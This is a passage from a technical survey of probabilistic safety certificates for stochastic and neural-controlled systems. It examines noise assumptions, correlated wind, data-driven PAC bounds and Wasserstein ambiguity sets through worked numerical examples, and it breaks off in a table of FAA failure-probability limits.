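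The argument for probabilistic guarantees starts from the difficulty of choosing W. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that engineers rarely know bounds on the disturbances, and that assuming such bounds makes controllers too cautious. Its example is robots that estimate their position with a Kalman filter or by mapping their surroundings, where the errors can be unbounded. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, point out that a state driven only by Brownian motion can reach any point after any positive time. A worst-case analysis of all possible noise therefore cannot rule out any state.

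One response is to cut the noise off at, say, five standard deviations. But the proof then holds only while the noise stays inside W, and estimating how often it leaves W again requires a probabilistic argument. With the controller on, the truncation bound in the running example rises by 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. It reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, after about 1.7 million steps, or about five hours at 100 steps a second.

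### Models with both kinds of disturbance

Many machines face both kinds of disturbance. A drone may meet a steady wind with a known maximum speed as well as rapid, random turbulence. The set-erosion papers cover this case with the model

x' = f(x, d, k) + v,

where d is any disturbance from a bounded set D, and v is random. The guarantee is that for every sequence of disturbances d from D, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ over the random noise v. The noise-free run now includes d, so the verifier has to check every possible sequence of bounded disturbances but no random noise. The vehicle and drone experiments above both have this form, with bounded disturbances to the vehicle's turning rate and to the drone's velocity.

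In the running example with the controller on, suppose wind pushes the state by up to 0.2 per step in either direction, in addition to the Gaussian noise. Without the noise, the wind can push the state at most 0.4 from the centre, which leaves a margin of 0.6. Set erosion then bounds the failure probability over ten steps by 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. In a purely worst-case treatment, the wind uses 0.2 of the disturbance limit of 0.5, which leaves 0.3 for the noise. Gaussian noise exceeds 0.3 with probability 0.0027 per step, so truncation gives a bound of 0.027 over ten steps, a thousand times higher.

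The bound holds even if the wind reacts to the noise. Because the system is linear and the same push from the wind enters both the random run and the noise-free run, it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Treating the wind as random could give a smaller bound, but the proof would then depend on how often the wind changes direction.

Other models divide the uncertainty differently. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (2026) treats linear systems where some of the uncertainty multiplies the state, as an unknown friction coefficient would. In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025), an adversary chooses the noise distribution at each step from an ambiguity set, but not the disturbance itself.

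## What the guarantees assume about the noise

Every bound described so far depends on a model of the disturbance v. If the real disturbances don't follow that model, the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the machine.

### What the main papers assume

Laurenti and Lahijanian, whose framework covers both barriers and interval models, assume the noise is "independent and identically distributed at every time step". *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* also explicitly assumes that the distribution does not depend on the state.

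Žikelić and colleagues draw the noise from "a specified probability distribution", so verification requires knowing that distribution. The distribution must also have bounded support or be a product of independent one-dimensional distributions, because the verifier divides the noise into cells. Badings and colleagues require the state space and the set of possible noise values to be compact, which here means closed and bounded.

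For set erosion, Liu and colleagues need sub-Gaussian noise. In one dimension, this means that E[v] = 0 and

E[exp(λv)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ.

The number σ² is called the variance proxy, and it may differ from step to step. Every bounded distribution with mean zero satisfies the condition for some σ, but that σ can be much larger than the standard deviation.

All these methods also assume that the policy reads the true state.

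Some of the assumptions are easy to relax if the engineer knows how the noise behaves. The engineer can include a known non-zero mean in the dynamics f, as well as a known dependence on the state or action, as in x' = 0.5x + xv. The proofs also often require less than the papers assume. For the barrier x², the next disturbance only has to have mean zero and a variance of at most 0.01, conditional on the past.

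| Method | What it uses about the noise | Needs independence between steps? | Can the distribution change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier x² | mean and variance | only enough to fix the mean and limit the variance, given the past | yes, within the variance limit |
| Exponential barrier | the whole distribution, especially the tails | yes | only if the growth condition holds for each distribution |
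| RASM, ordinary or logarithmic | the whole distribution | yes | only if the expected fall holds for each distribution |
| Interval model | bounds on every transition probability | yes | only if the intervals cover each distribution |
| Set erosion | mean zero and a variance proxy | yes | yes, with a known proxy for each step |
| Truncation | the probability of leaving W at each step | no | yes |

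### Disturbances that persist

If one Gaussian draw v repeats for all ten steps of the running example with the controller off, the disturbance at any single step still has exactly the distribution that the proof assumed. Starting from 0.25, the state after ten steps is 0.25 + 10v, so the system stays safe only if v lies between −0.125 and 0.075. The probability of this is about 0.668, compared with 0.988 for independent draws. The lower bound of 0.8375 that the barrier x² certified for the safety probability therefore no longer holds.

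The proof fails at the growth condition. For a given v,

(x + v)² = x² + 2xv + v²,

and the middle term averages to zero only if the current state carries no information about v. Here it does, because v has been pushing the state in the same direction since the first step. The expected value of x² after ten steps is 0.0625 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.0625, instead of 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625.

Partial correlation between disturbances also makes failure more likely. Suppose the correlation between disturbances j steps apart is aʲ. For a system that starts at 0.25, the probability of being outside the safe set at step 10 is 0.009 for a = 0, 0.078 for a = 0.5 and 0.26 for a = 0.9. Only the last of these exceeds the certified failure probability of 0.1625.

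### Rare, large jumps

Now suppose the controller is on and the noise is zero except for rare jumps of +1.5 or −1.5, equally likely. For the variance to stay at 0.01, a jump must occur with probability 0.01/1.5² ≈ 0.0044 per step. The controller keeps the state close to the centre between jumps, so every jump carries it out of the safe set. The probability of at least one jump in ten steps is 1 − (1 − 0.0044)¹⁰ ≈ 0.044.

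The exponential barrier's certified upper bound on the failure probability, 1.2 × 10⁻¹², is now too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁰. The bound of 0.1625 certified with the barrier x² still holds because its proof used only the mean and variance of the noise.

The barrier x⁴ comes between the two. With the controller on, it certified a bound of 0.0075 using the fourth moment of Gaussian noise, E[v⁴] = 0.0003. The jump noise has a fourth moment of 0.0225, and with that value x⁴ certifies a bound of only 0.23, which is worse than the bound from x².

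This jump noise is bounded, independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, so it meets those general conditions. The proof fails because it was written for a different distribution. Laurenti and Lahijanian also assume that transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state, which is not true when the noise can take only three values. Spreading each value over a narrow range would restore the smoothness and barely change the failure probability. The jump noise is also sub-Gaussian, but its smallest valid σ is about 0.43, not 0.1. Set erosion gives no guarantee over ten steps with σ = 0.43, and using σ = 0.1 would produce a false failure bound of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴.

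### Tighter bounds use more of the distribution

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* compares conditions that use different amounts of information. One uses Markov's inequality and needs a mean and an upper limit. Another uses Cantelli's inequality and needs a mean and a variance. For noise with mean zero, Cantelli's inequality is

P(v ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

In the running example with the controller on, a state at the edge of the safe set leaves on that side only if the disturbance is at least 0.5. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of such a disturbance by 0.01/0.26 = 1/26, or about 0.038, while the Gaussian formula gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

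Narrowing this gap requires a further assumption about the noise distribution, usually about its tails. Noise that equals 0.5 with probability 1/26 and −0.02 otherwise has mean zero and variance 0.01, and it reaches 0.5 exactly as often as the inequality allows. Any bound that uses only the mean and variance must cover this noise, so it cannot be below 1/26.

Santoyo and colleagues' formula lowers the bound obtained with x² from 0.1625 to 0.152 without using any information about the noise beyond its mean and variance. The further reduction to 10⁻¹² depends on the noise being Gaussian.

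Even a modest error in the noise level matters at that scale. If the standard deviation is 0.13 instead of 0.1, the true failure probability with the controller on is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 250 times the bound certified with the exponential barrier. The exponential barrier gives no bound once the standard deviation reaches 1/√60 ≈ 0.129, because its expected next value becomes infinite. The barrier x² still gives a bound at 0.13, which rises from 0.1625 to 0.23.

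### Cutting off the tails

Requiring bounded noise makes verification easier but excludes Gaussian noise. The linear task in Žikelić and colleagues' experiments uses triangular noise, whose density falls in a straight line to zero. A symmetric triangular distribution ends √6 ≈ 2.45 standard deviations from its mean. Gaussian noise with the same variance lands farther than that from the mean about once in 70 steps.

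Cutting a Gaussian off at five standard deviations instead, as in the truncation bound, adds 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step to the failure probability. A 99.9999% certificate allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, which the added term exceeds after two steps. A cut at 6.5 standard deviations adds less than 10⁻⁷ over 1,000 steps, but the verifier must cover a wider range of noise.

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that its definition of a system implicitly assumes that the state never leaves the modelled region. For most systems, this assumption cannot hold if the region is bounded and the noise is unbounded. A simple remedy is to count every exit from the region as a failure.

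### Changing conditions

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on nine days out of ten and 0.278 on the tenth, which is windy. The variance averaged over all days is still 0.01. With the controller off, a run that starts at 0.25 on the windy day has a 0.27 probability of being outside the safe set at step 10, so the bound of 0.1625 is false for that day.

The same bound still holds on average over all days. On each kind of day, x² bounds the failure probability by 0.0625 plus ten times that day's variance, and these bounds average to 0.1625. An operator who flies every day could rely on this average, but it does not bound the failure probability for a passenger who boards on the windy day.

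The exponential barrier's bound does not hold when the failure probability is averaged over days. On a windy day, the system with the controller on has a probability of about 0.0019 of being outside the safe set at step 10. If one day in ten is windy, the average failure probability is at least 0.00019, about 10⁸ times the certified figure.

The growth condition can hold when the noise grows with distance from the centre, provided the controller is on. The barrier x² then allows a variance of up to 0.01 + 0.75x² at state x, because the controller's pull offsets the extra noise. At the edge of the safe set, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.87. With the controller off, any increase in the variance breaks the growth condition.

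### Bias and sensor errors

An unknown bias can break the guarantee as badly as correlation can. With the controller off, a steady push of 0.05 per step, half the noise's standard deviation, moves the average state from 0.25 to 0.75 in ten steps. The system is then outside the safe set at step 10 with probability about 0.21, again more than the bound of 0.1625 certified using x².

Sensor errors enter through the policy. If the controller reads x + e instead of x, its action is −0.5(x + e), and the closed loop becomes

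x' = 0.5x − 0.5e + v.

If e is drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 at every step, the loop behaves as if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.112. For a neural network, the verifier can combine e and v into one larger disturbance and bound π(x + e) over both.

A miscalibrated sensor is harder to handle because its error does not change from step to step. With e = 0.3, the state settles around −0.3, and the failure probability over ten steps rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 4,000 times the bound certified with the exponential barrier. Errors from a Kalman filter also carry over from step to step, because the filter combines each new measurement with its previous estimate, so the proof has to include the estimate in the state.

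### What measured wind looks like

Wind is the standard example of a random disturbance, and measurements of it contradict the assumptions that the noise is independent and Gaussian. *Distributions and correlation properties of offshore wind speeds and wind speed increments* (Sim, Maass and Roman, 2024) analyses wind speeds recorded once a second for 20 months at a mast in the North Sea, with about 50 million values at each height.

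The correlation between wind speeds at different times decays very slowly. Uncorrelated noise has a flat power spectrum, meaning that it fluctuates equally strongly at every frequency. The measured wind spectrum is flat only below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ hertz, so Sim and colleagues believe that wind fluctuations are uncorrelated only on time scales longer than about nine hours. A controller running at 100 steps a second takes more than three million steps in that time. Over ten steps, or a tenth of a second, the large-scale wind hardly changes, so one repeated value of v describes it better than ten independent draws.

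Changes in wind speed over short intervals are also far from Gaussian. Over distances of up to about 100 metres, or a matter of seconds at typical wind speeds, their distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, so large changes are much more frequent than a Gaussian would predict. *Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds* notes that most technical work nevertheless assumes Gaussian fluctuations, which can make the probability of large events appear negligible when it is significant.

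Gusts do not arrive independently. *On the statistics of wind gusts* finds that the waiting times between gusts above a given strength follow a power law, as the times between earthquakes do. If gusts were independent draws, the probability of a wait would fall exponentially with its length.

Wind measurements support the windy-day example too. *Is the Weibull distribution really suited for wind statistics modeling* (2012) reports heavy tails in the wind at a weather station and models them as Gaussian noise whose standard deviation changes over time. In *Statistical analysis of wind speed fluctuation and increments* (2008), the distribution of changes in wind speed over longer intervals approached a Gaussian on two days but kept its heavy tails on a third.

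None of these instruments measured the force on a moving vehicle. A drone's speed, shape and motor response all filter the wind before it affects the state, and an average over many small, fast eddies may be closer to Gaussian than the measured wind. The measurements therefore do not supply a noise distribution for a drone, but they mean that anyone who assumes independent Gaussian gusts needs to justify that assumption.

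### Adding a noise filter to the state

The standard repair for correlated noise is to model how the noise itself evolves. A filter turns independent random inputs into a correlated signal, and the filter's memory becomes an extra state variable. In the running example with the controller on, we can write

x' = 0.5x + v, v' = 0.9v + w,

where w is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 0.0019. The disturbance v keeps its variance of 0.01, but successive values now have a correlation of 0.9. The pair (x, v) is a Markov process, so the earlier proofs apply to it.

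The old exponential bound does not hold for this system. The correlation raises the standard deviation of x to about 0.19, and the system is outside the safe set at step 10 with probability about 10⁻⁷, compared with the certified bound of 1.2 × 10⁻¹².

A valid barrier for the pair is

B(x, v) = (0.25x² − 0.4xv + v²) / 0.21.

For any given x, the smallest value of B over all v is x², so B is at least 1 on every unsafe state. Its expected growth in one step is

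(0.0019 − 0.1875x² + 0.47xv − 0.3v²) / 0.21.

The sum of the terms in x and v is never positive, so β = 0.0019/0.21 ≈ 0.0090. If v starts with mean zero and variance 0.01, independently of x, the average of B at the worst start is 0.122. The failure probability over ten steps is therefore at most 0.122 + 0.090 ≈ 0.21. This bound is slightly weaker than the 0.1625 for independent noise, but it holds for noise that the original proof did not cover.

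The main drawback is the extra dimension that each filter adds. An interval model with 100 cells for x and 50 for v has 5,000 cells, and the number of pairs of cells rises from 10,000 to 25 million. A rigid-body drone with one wind filter for each direction has 15 state variables instead of 12, so a grid with ten cells per axis has 1,000 times as many cells. Neural certificates trained together with their controllers have handled at most four state variables, and a single filter takes up one of them.

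The filtered model also violates an assumption of Laurenti and Lahijanian's convergence proof, that transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. In this model, x and v determine the next x exactly, so the probability of landing in a given range of x jumps from 0 to 1 as the state changes. The interval model still gives valid bounds, but the theorem no longer ensures that they converge to the true probability.

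The filter also has to match the real disturbance. At high frequencies, the spectrum of measured wind falls as frequency to the power −5/3, whereas the output spectrum of a filter with one state variable falls as frequency to the power −2. Matching the wind more closely over a wide range of frequencies requires several filters, each with its own state variable. If the filter is linear and its input w is Gaussian, its output v is also Gaussian, so the filter can model the disturbance's correlation but not its heavy tails.

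### Certificates under changed disturbances

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to certificates when the disturbances change, in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. Their monitor watches a single run and bets at each step that the certificate will rise by more than its conditions allow on average. It starts with one unit of money and raises an alarm when it has 20. While the conditions hold, no betting strategy can make money on average, so by the maximal inequality for supermartingales, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/20.

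One study used 16 of the controller-certificate pairs from Badings and colleagues' work and left both networks unchanged. It added slipping on rough terrain, fluctuating sensor errors, random gusts on the pendulum or a constant actuator bias, depending on the task. Each pair ran 50 times at each of three disturbance strengths, for 48 settings in total. The best monitor, which gives more weight to past observations from nearby states, raised an alarm in 43.1% of the runs. Two simpler monitors did so in about 11%.

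These percentages do not measure how often the disturbances broke the certificates. To get longer runs, Giacobbe and colleagues also slowed the systems' motion and reduced their noise, and they did not verify the certificates for these altered systems, even without the added disturbances. Without those disturbances, each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. An alarm also concerns the certificate's conditions, so it does not mean that the system became unsafe.

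The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate still holds. In a separate test on a linear system with a known certificate, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the controller's action by 5%, which violated the certificate's condition at every step. Each monitor missed the violation in more than half of the runs, even though runs could last up to 32,768 observations. When they weakened the action by 20%, every monitor detected the violation in every run, but the median delay was between about 1,300 and 2,300 observations.

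## When the noise distribution is known only from data

Engineers rarely know the noise distribution, but they can often record samples of it. If they know the physics, a logged flight is enough, because the gap between the measured next state and the one the model predicts without noise is one draw of v. A guarantee computed from such samples has two layers:

with confidence 1 − γ over the samples, the safety probability is at least p.

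Researchers call statements of this kind probably approximately correct, or PAC.

In the running example with the controller on, the system cannot leave the safe set as long as every disturbance is at most 0.5 in size. Suppose we record 1,000 independent draws and none exceeds 0.5. If each draw exceeds 0.5 with probability q, the probability of this record is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 0.01 for any q above 0.0046. So with 99% confidence, q is at most 0.0046 and the probability of staying safe for ten steps is at least (1 − 0.0046)¹⁰ ≈ 0.955.

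The data-based bound on the failure probability is 0.045, much looser than the exponential barrier's bound of about 10⁻¹² for Gaussian noise. But it assumes only that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so it still holds for the noise with rare jumps of ±1.5, where the true failure probability is 0.044.

### What the confidence refers to

The 0.955 is a probability over future disturbances, and the 99% is a probability over the recorded data. There is at most a 1% chance of recording data that makes a dangerous machine look safe.

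The 99% is a lower bound on the probability that the test avoids issuing a false certificate, not the probability that a particular certificate is true. Suppose every machine in a factory has a 0.005 probability per step of a jump that throws it out of the safe set. The true safety probability is then 0.951, so no machine should be certified. About 0.7% of them pass the test anyway, which is within the permitted 1%, and all the certificates issued are false.

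Across many data sets, the chance that a machine passes the test and then fails its next ten-step run is at most γ plus the failure bound, or 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.955 does not give any individual machine's safety probability. Because the two terms add, a tiny failure bound helps little unless γ is comparably small. If the bound is 10⁻⁶ and γ is 0.01, the sum is still about 1%.

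Repeating the test until it passes weakens the guarantee. An engineer who draws up to ten fresh data sets and keeps the first that passes can claim only 90% confidence. The guarantee also covers only calm days if all the samples come from them.

### Estimating transition probabilities by counting

In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) build an interval model of a linear system from noise samples. They design the controller so that the transition probabilities are easy to estimate. Each action has a target point d, usually the centre of a cell, and the controller chooses the input that would bring the system exactly to d if there were no noise. In the running example, this input is u = d − x. With noise v, the next state is d + v from every state in the cell, so all these states share the same transition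 probabilities. An action is available in a cell only if the actuators are strong enough to bring the system to d from every state in it.

To estimate a transition, they add d to each of the N noise samples and count how many land in the destination cell. If k of them do, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability within

k/N ± √( ln(2/α) / (2N) )

with confidence at least 1 − α. Badings and colleagues use binomial probabilities instead, which give narrower intervals when the probability is near 0 or 1. The lower end is the probability at which k or more hits would occur with a chance of only α/(2N), and the upper end is the one at which k or fewer would. The classical Clopper-Pearson interval has the same form with α/2, so theirs is somewhat wider than necessary.

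The final guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct. If each of the m intervals is wrong with probability at most α, the probability that any is wrong is at most mα. Setting α = γ/m therefore gives an overall confidence of at least 1 − γ.

In the largest test, a satellite has to dock with another while avoiding a third. The model has six state variables and 158,125 cells, with one action per cell, which would naively mean 25 billion transition probabilities. On a regular grid, however, a transition probability depends only on the position of the destination relative to the target point, so only about 6.4 million of them are different. An overall confidence of 95% then needs α = 0.05/6,358,270 ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻⁹. The width of the Hoeffding interval depends on α only through a logarithm, so the interval is only 2.3 times as wide as at α = 0.05.

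The model had 339 million transitions with 3,200 samples. With 20,000 samples it had 560 million, too many to fit in the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory. Badings and colleagues then merged cells with similar success probabilities at each step, which made both cases solvable. For 3,200 samples, the certified reach-avoid probability was 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulation.

When no sample lands in a cell, Badings and colleagues set the probability of moving to that cell to 0, which undermines their stated confidence. Their own formula allows a probability of up to about 0.0085 in the satellite example. If the cell is unsafe, a crash there has probability 0 in the model. Gaussian noise gives every cell a positive probability, so the zero is always wrong for such noise. With the jump noise, the probability that 100 samples contain no jump is 0.64.

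A second test involves a drone with six state variables, flying for 64 steps in gusty wind. It also includes an ordinary model that takes k/N as the exact probability. Controllers built from the ordinary model succeeded much less often in simulation than it predicted, while the interval model's guarantees held throughout. The interval model guaranteed the required 0.75 probability of success once it had 3,200 samples. However, the test used α = 0.01 for each of at least 25,515 transitions, so adding up the error probabilities leaves no overall confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, restoring 95% overall confidence could take about 4.5 times as many samples for intervals of the same width. The proof also assumes independent disturbances, but the Dryden gust model used for the wind produces correlated ones.

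### Ambiguity sets

A different approach is to compute the guarantee for every distribution that is close to the samples. This requires a measure of distance between distributions. If we picture a distribution as a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. For a general order r ≥ 1, it is

W_r(μ, ν) = min ( E|v − w|ʳ )^(1/r),

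where v has distribution μ, w has distribution ν, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. The Wasserstein ball of radius θ around ν contains every distribution μ with W_r(μ, ν) ≤ θ. With data, the centre ν is usually the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each of the N samples. The ball is the ambiguity set, and the guarantee is valid if the true distribution lies inside it.

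The backward recursion changes in one place. The failure probability V(k, x) is still 1 on the unsafe set, but elsewhere it becomes

V(k, x) = the largest value of E[V(k+1, x')] over all noise distributions in the ball.

*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* derives the equivalent recursion for the probability of success, with a choice of action at each step, and proves that an optimal policy exists. The worst distribution may differ from step to step and may depend on the current state and action. If the true distribution is unknown but fixed, the result is valid but pessimistic. Requiring one distribution for all steps would be more accurate, but the recursion would fail because the steps could no longer be solved separately.

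Allowing the distribution to change also covers mildly correlated noise, as long as the distribution of the next disturbance, given the past, always stays in the ball. A constant wind violates this condition unless the ball is very large, because its next value is certain after one step.

A computer cannot search through every distribution in the ball, but a duality theorem reduces the search to one number λ ≥ 0. The largest expected value equals the minimum over λ of

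λθʳ + the average over the samples vᵢ of max over v of [ V(k+1, f(x, π(x), v)) − λ|v − vᵢ|ʳ ].

Each sample may move to a more harmful value v, but the move incurs a penalty of λ times the rth power of the distance. No sample moves if λ is very large, and all samples move to the worst possible disturbance if λ = 0.

### How many samples a small failure probability takes

Suppose one step remains, the noise is additive, and every sample leads to a next state at distance d from the unsafe set. Moving a fraction θ/d of the probability a distance d, into the unsafe set, gives an average distance moved of θ, so the resulting distribution is still in the ball. Its failure probability is θ/d. Setting λ = 1/d in the dual formula shows that no distribution in the ball gives a higher failure probability, so the certified failure probability is θ/d.

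Certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at d = 1 thus requires θ to be at most 10⁻⁶. A ball this small contains the true distribution only if the samples determine that distribution equally precisely. The distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means, and the mean of N samples with standard deviation 0.1 has a standard error of 0.1/√N. For this error alone to stay below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, N must be at least 3.8 × 10¹⁰, which would take twelve years to record at 100 samples a second.

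In several dimensions, the samples also have to fill the space. For example, the noise might be uniform on a cube, with standard deviation 0.1 along each axis. If the balls of radius 2 × 10⁻⁶ around the samples cover less than half of the cube, more than half of the probability has to move farther than 2 × 10⁻⁶ to reach a sample, so the average distance exceeds 10⁻⁶. Covering half of the cube takes at least 6 × 10¹⁴ samples in three dimensions and 2.6 × 10³⁰ in six.

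Fournier and Guillin's concentration theorem for empirical distributions gives sufficient sample sizes that grow at the same rates. If the noise has light enough tails and θ is small, a number of samples proportional to ln(1/γ)/θ² in one dimension, or ln(1/γ)/θⁿ in n ≥ 3 dimensions, is enough for confidence 1 − γ. The constants of proportionality depend on the noise.

A method that allows for arbitrary rare jumps needs at least about three million samples to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per step at 95% confidence, because a smaller sample has more than a 5% chance of missing a jump of that probability. The order-1 Wasserstein ball needs more than 10,000 times as many samples, even in one dimension, because it counts moving all the probability by a distance of 10⁻⁶ the same as moving a millionth of it by a distance of 1.

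A ball of order 2 penalises long moves more heavily, so the certified failure probability becomes (θ/d)² and a radius of 10⁻³ is enough. At least three million samples are still needed unless something other than the data rules out rare jumps.

For moderate probabilities, ambiguity sets are far more practical. Suppose the barrier is x² and the ambiguity set is an order-2 ball of radius θ = 0.01 around samples with mean 0 and variance 0.01. If the next state would be m without noise, its expected square is at most (√(m² + 0.01) + θ)². With the controller on, the largest expected growth is (0.1 + 0.01)² = 0.0121, at the centre, and the failure bound over ten steps rises from 0.1625 to 0.18. With the controller off, the bound rises to 0.36 because the worst distribution can push the state outwards at every step. The argument about the mean gives a minimum of only about 400 samples for this radius.

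### Experiments with ambiguity sets

*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) combines ambiguity sets with finite models. The controller switches between a finite number of modes, such as eight headings for a vehicle, and each mode can have nonlinear dynamics. The method first builds an interval model for the distribution at the centre of the ball. It then lets probability move between cells, as long as the total movement, measured using the shortest distance between cells, stays within the radius. Neighbouring cells touch, so moving probability between them adds nothing to this total. The resulting bound is valid but pessimistic when the grid is coarse.

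Widening the intervals to cover the whole ball instead would let each transition use the full radius separately. For the vehicle, with 1,600 cells, 40 steps and a radius of 0.005, the widened intervals gave an average gap of 0.83 between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, compared with 0.05 for a shared transport budget. With the shared budget, the gap grew to 0.18 at a radius of 0.01 and to 0.33 at 0.015.

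The shared budget requires solving a linear program for every cell, mode and step, which took a standard solver ten hours. A dual formulation with two variables reduced the time to 76 seconds.

These data-driven tests used 10 samples for the vehicle and 20 for a nonlinear system with four modes. Gracia and colleagues treat the radius as a tuning parameter, so their results have no confidence level. They also use a ball around a known Gaussian to guard against later changes in the noise. A radius of 0.0127 covered Gaussians with 1.7 times the original variance, and the average gap without a deadline was 0.13.

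*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* tests how much the ball helps when data are scarce. A heater has to bring a room to a target temperature within 12 steps, with probability at least 0.9. Each of 100 trials compares a controller computed using the ball with one computed as if the empirical distribution were exact. With five samples and a radius of 0.05, the controller computed using the ball met the requirement in every trial, while the other met it in 66%. With 40 samples and a radius of 0.005, the figures were 100% and 86%.

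This success is empirical, as the paper acknowledges, because the proof applies only if the ball contains the true distribution. The test noise is uniform between −0.12 and 0.12. The mean of 40 such samples differs from the true mean by more than 0.005 about two-thirds of the time, and the ball then excludes the true distribution.

The paper also uses barriers. For a one-dimensional polynomial system, it used five samples and an order-2 ball of radius 0.1 to certify a safety probability of 0.90 over 40 steps, and 99.3% of simulated runs were safe. But the true noise distribution is a Gaussian cut off at −4 and 1, and no five points can come within 0.1 of it because they are too few to cover its range. The 0.90 bound is therefore valid for the distributions in the ball but does not cover the simulated noise. For a system with four state variables, the certified probability was 0.92 over 100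 steps, and 98.1% of simulated runs were safe.

### Checking barrier conditions on samples

The calculation at the start of this section used a known set of harmless disturbances, those between −0.5 and 0.5. For most systems, finding such a set is part of the problem. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, search for a barrier and let the samples determine which disturbances it tolerates. They look for a function h with two properties:

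- h(x) ≤ 0 at every unsafe state that the system can reach in one step from the safe set;
- h(x') ≥ 0.99 · h(x) for every safe x and every sampled disturbance.

If the second condition held for all possible disturbances, the system could never leave the set where h is positive. The samples show only that it holds for most of them. When h is a weighted sum of m fixed functions, such as the monomials of a polynomial, a theorem from scenario optimisation gives the required number of samples:

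N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + m).

With confidence 1 − γ, the probability that a new disturbance violates the condition at any state is at most ε. Since the same disturbances satisfy the condition at every state, the chance of a violation does not depend on where the system goes, and the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. A function with more coefficients requires more samples, because it can fit the recorded disturbances and still fail on new ones.

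For a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, m is 15. With ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, the formula requires about 4,400 samples. On one such system, Wu and colleagues certified a safety probability of 0.951 over five steps, starting from any state in a set that covered 65% of the safe set. The worst-case version of the search found no suitable set at degree 4, but at degree 8 it found one that covered 45% of the safe set. The sampled search took almost eight minutes because every sample adds a constraint. For ε = 10⁻⁶ it would need 44 million samples, which is far fewer than the order-1 Wasserstein ball requires but too many for this kind of solver.

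Requiring the condition to hold for every sample can also be too strict. On a model of a jet engine with noise between −1.5 and 1.5, the search found nothing even for ε = 0.99. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses an ordinary stochastic barrier and replaces the expected value E[B(x')] with the average of B(x') over the samples plus an error allowance τ. This version adds only one constraint regardless of the number of samples, and it worked on the jet engine. However, it needs many more samples, over 20 million for typical settings in their experiments (coefficients with norm at most 8, τ = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence).

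The second version also guarantees safety for only one step, from one state fixed in advance. Each state has its own small chance that the sample average is misleading, and these chances could add up over the many states a run might visit. Wu and colleagues suggest that some earlier work on data-driven barriers may overlook a related difficulty, by applying a bound for a function chosen in advance to one chosen after seeing the data.

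### What the methods assume, and whether they cover neural controllers

All these methods need a known model of the physics, and only the noise distribution is unknown.

| Method | Systems | Noise | Steps covered | Most state variables tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (Badings and colleagues) | linear | independent, one fixed distribution | any number | 6 |
| Ambiguity set with a finite model (Gracia and colleagues) | finitely many modes, additive noise | distribution within a chosen radius | any number | 2 |
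| Ambiguity set with a barrier (*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis*) | polynomial | bounded, distribution within a chosen radius | finite | 4 |
| Barrier checked on every sample (Wu and colleagues) | continuous in theory, polynomial in tests | bounded, independent, one fixed distribution | finite | 6 |
| Barrier with a sample average (Wu and colleagues) | continuous in theory, polynomial in tests | bounded, independent, one fixed distribution | one | 6 |

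None of the four papers tests a neural controller. The first three compute their own controllers, whereas Wu and colleagues start from a given closed loop. Their theorems apply to any continuous closed loop, including one with a neural policy, but the solver in their experiments needs polynomials. They also describe a later method for switched systems that uses a finite model, learns an ambiguity set from data, and allows noise to enter the dynamics nonlinearly.

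We can adapt the counting method to a neural controller, but the intervals become wider. In the running example with the controller on, states in the earlier cell [0.2, 0.3] move to between 0.1 and 0.15 before the noise arrives. We bound the probability of landing between 0.1 and 0.2 by counting the samples that lead there from every state in the cell for the lower bound, and from at least one state for the upper bound. Even with unlimited samples of the Gaussian noise, the resulting interval is [0.19, 0.53], compared with [0.341, 0.383] from the Gaussian formula.

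## Reading a certified failure probability against engineering targets

The best neural certificates bound the failure probability of a single run at 10⁻⁶, while aviation guidance limits the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. An engineer cannot compare the two numbers directly because they have different units and refer to different events.

### What the targets count

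The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability of a failure according to how severe its effects would be. The table shows the three strictest limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's current guidance for large aircraft.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Major | significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
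| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
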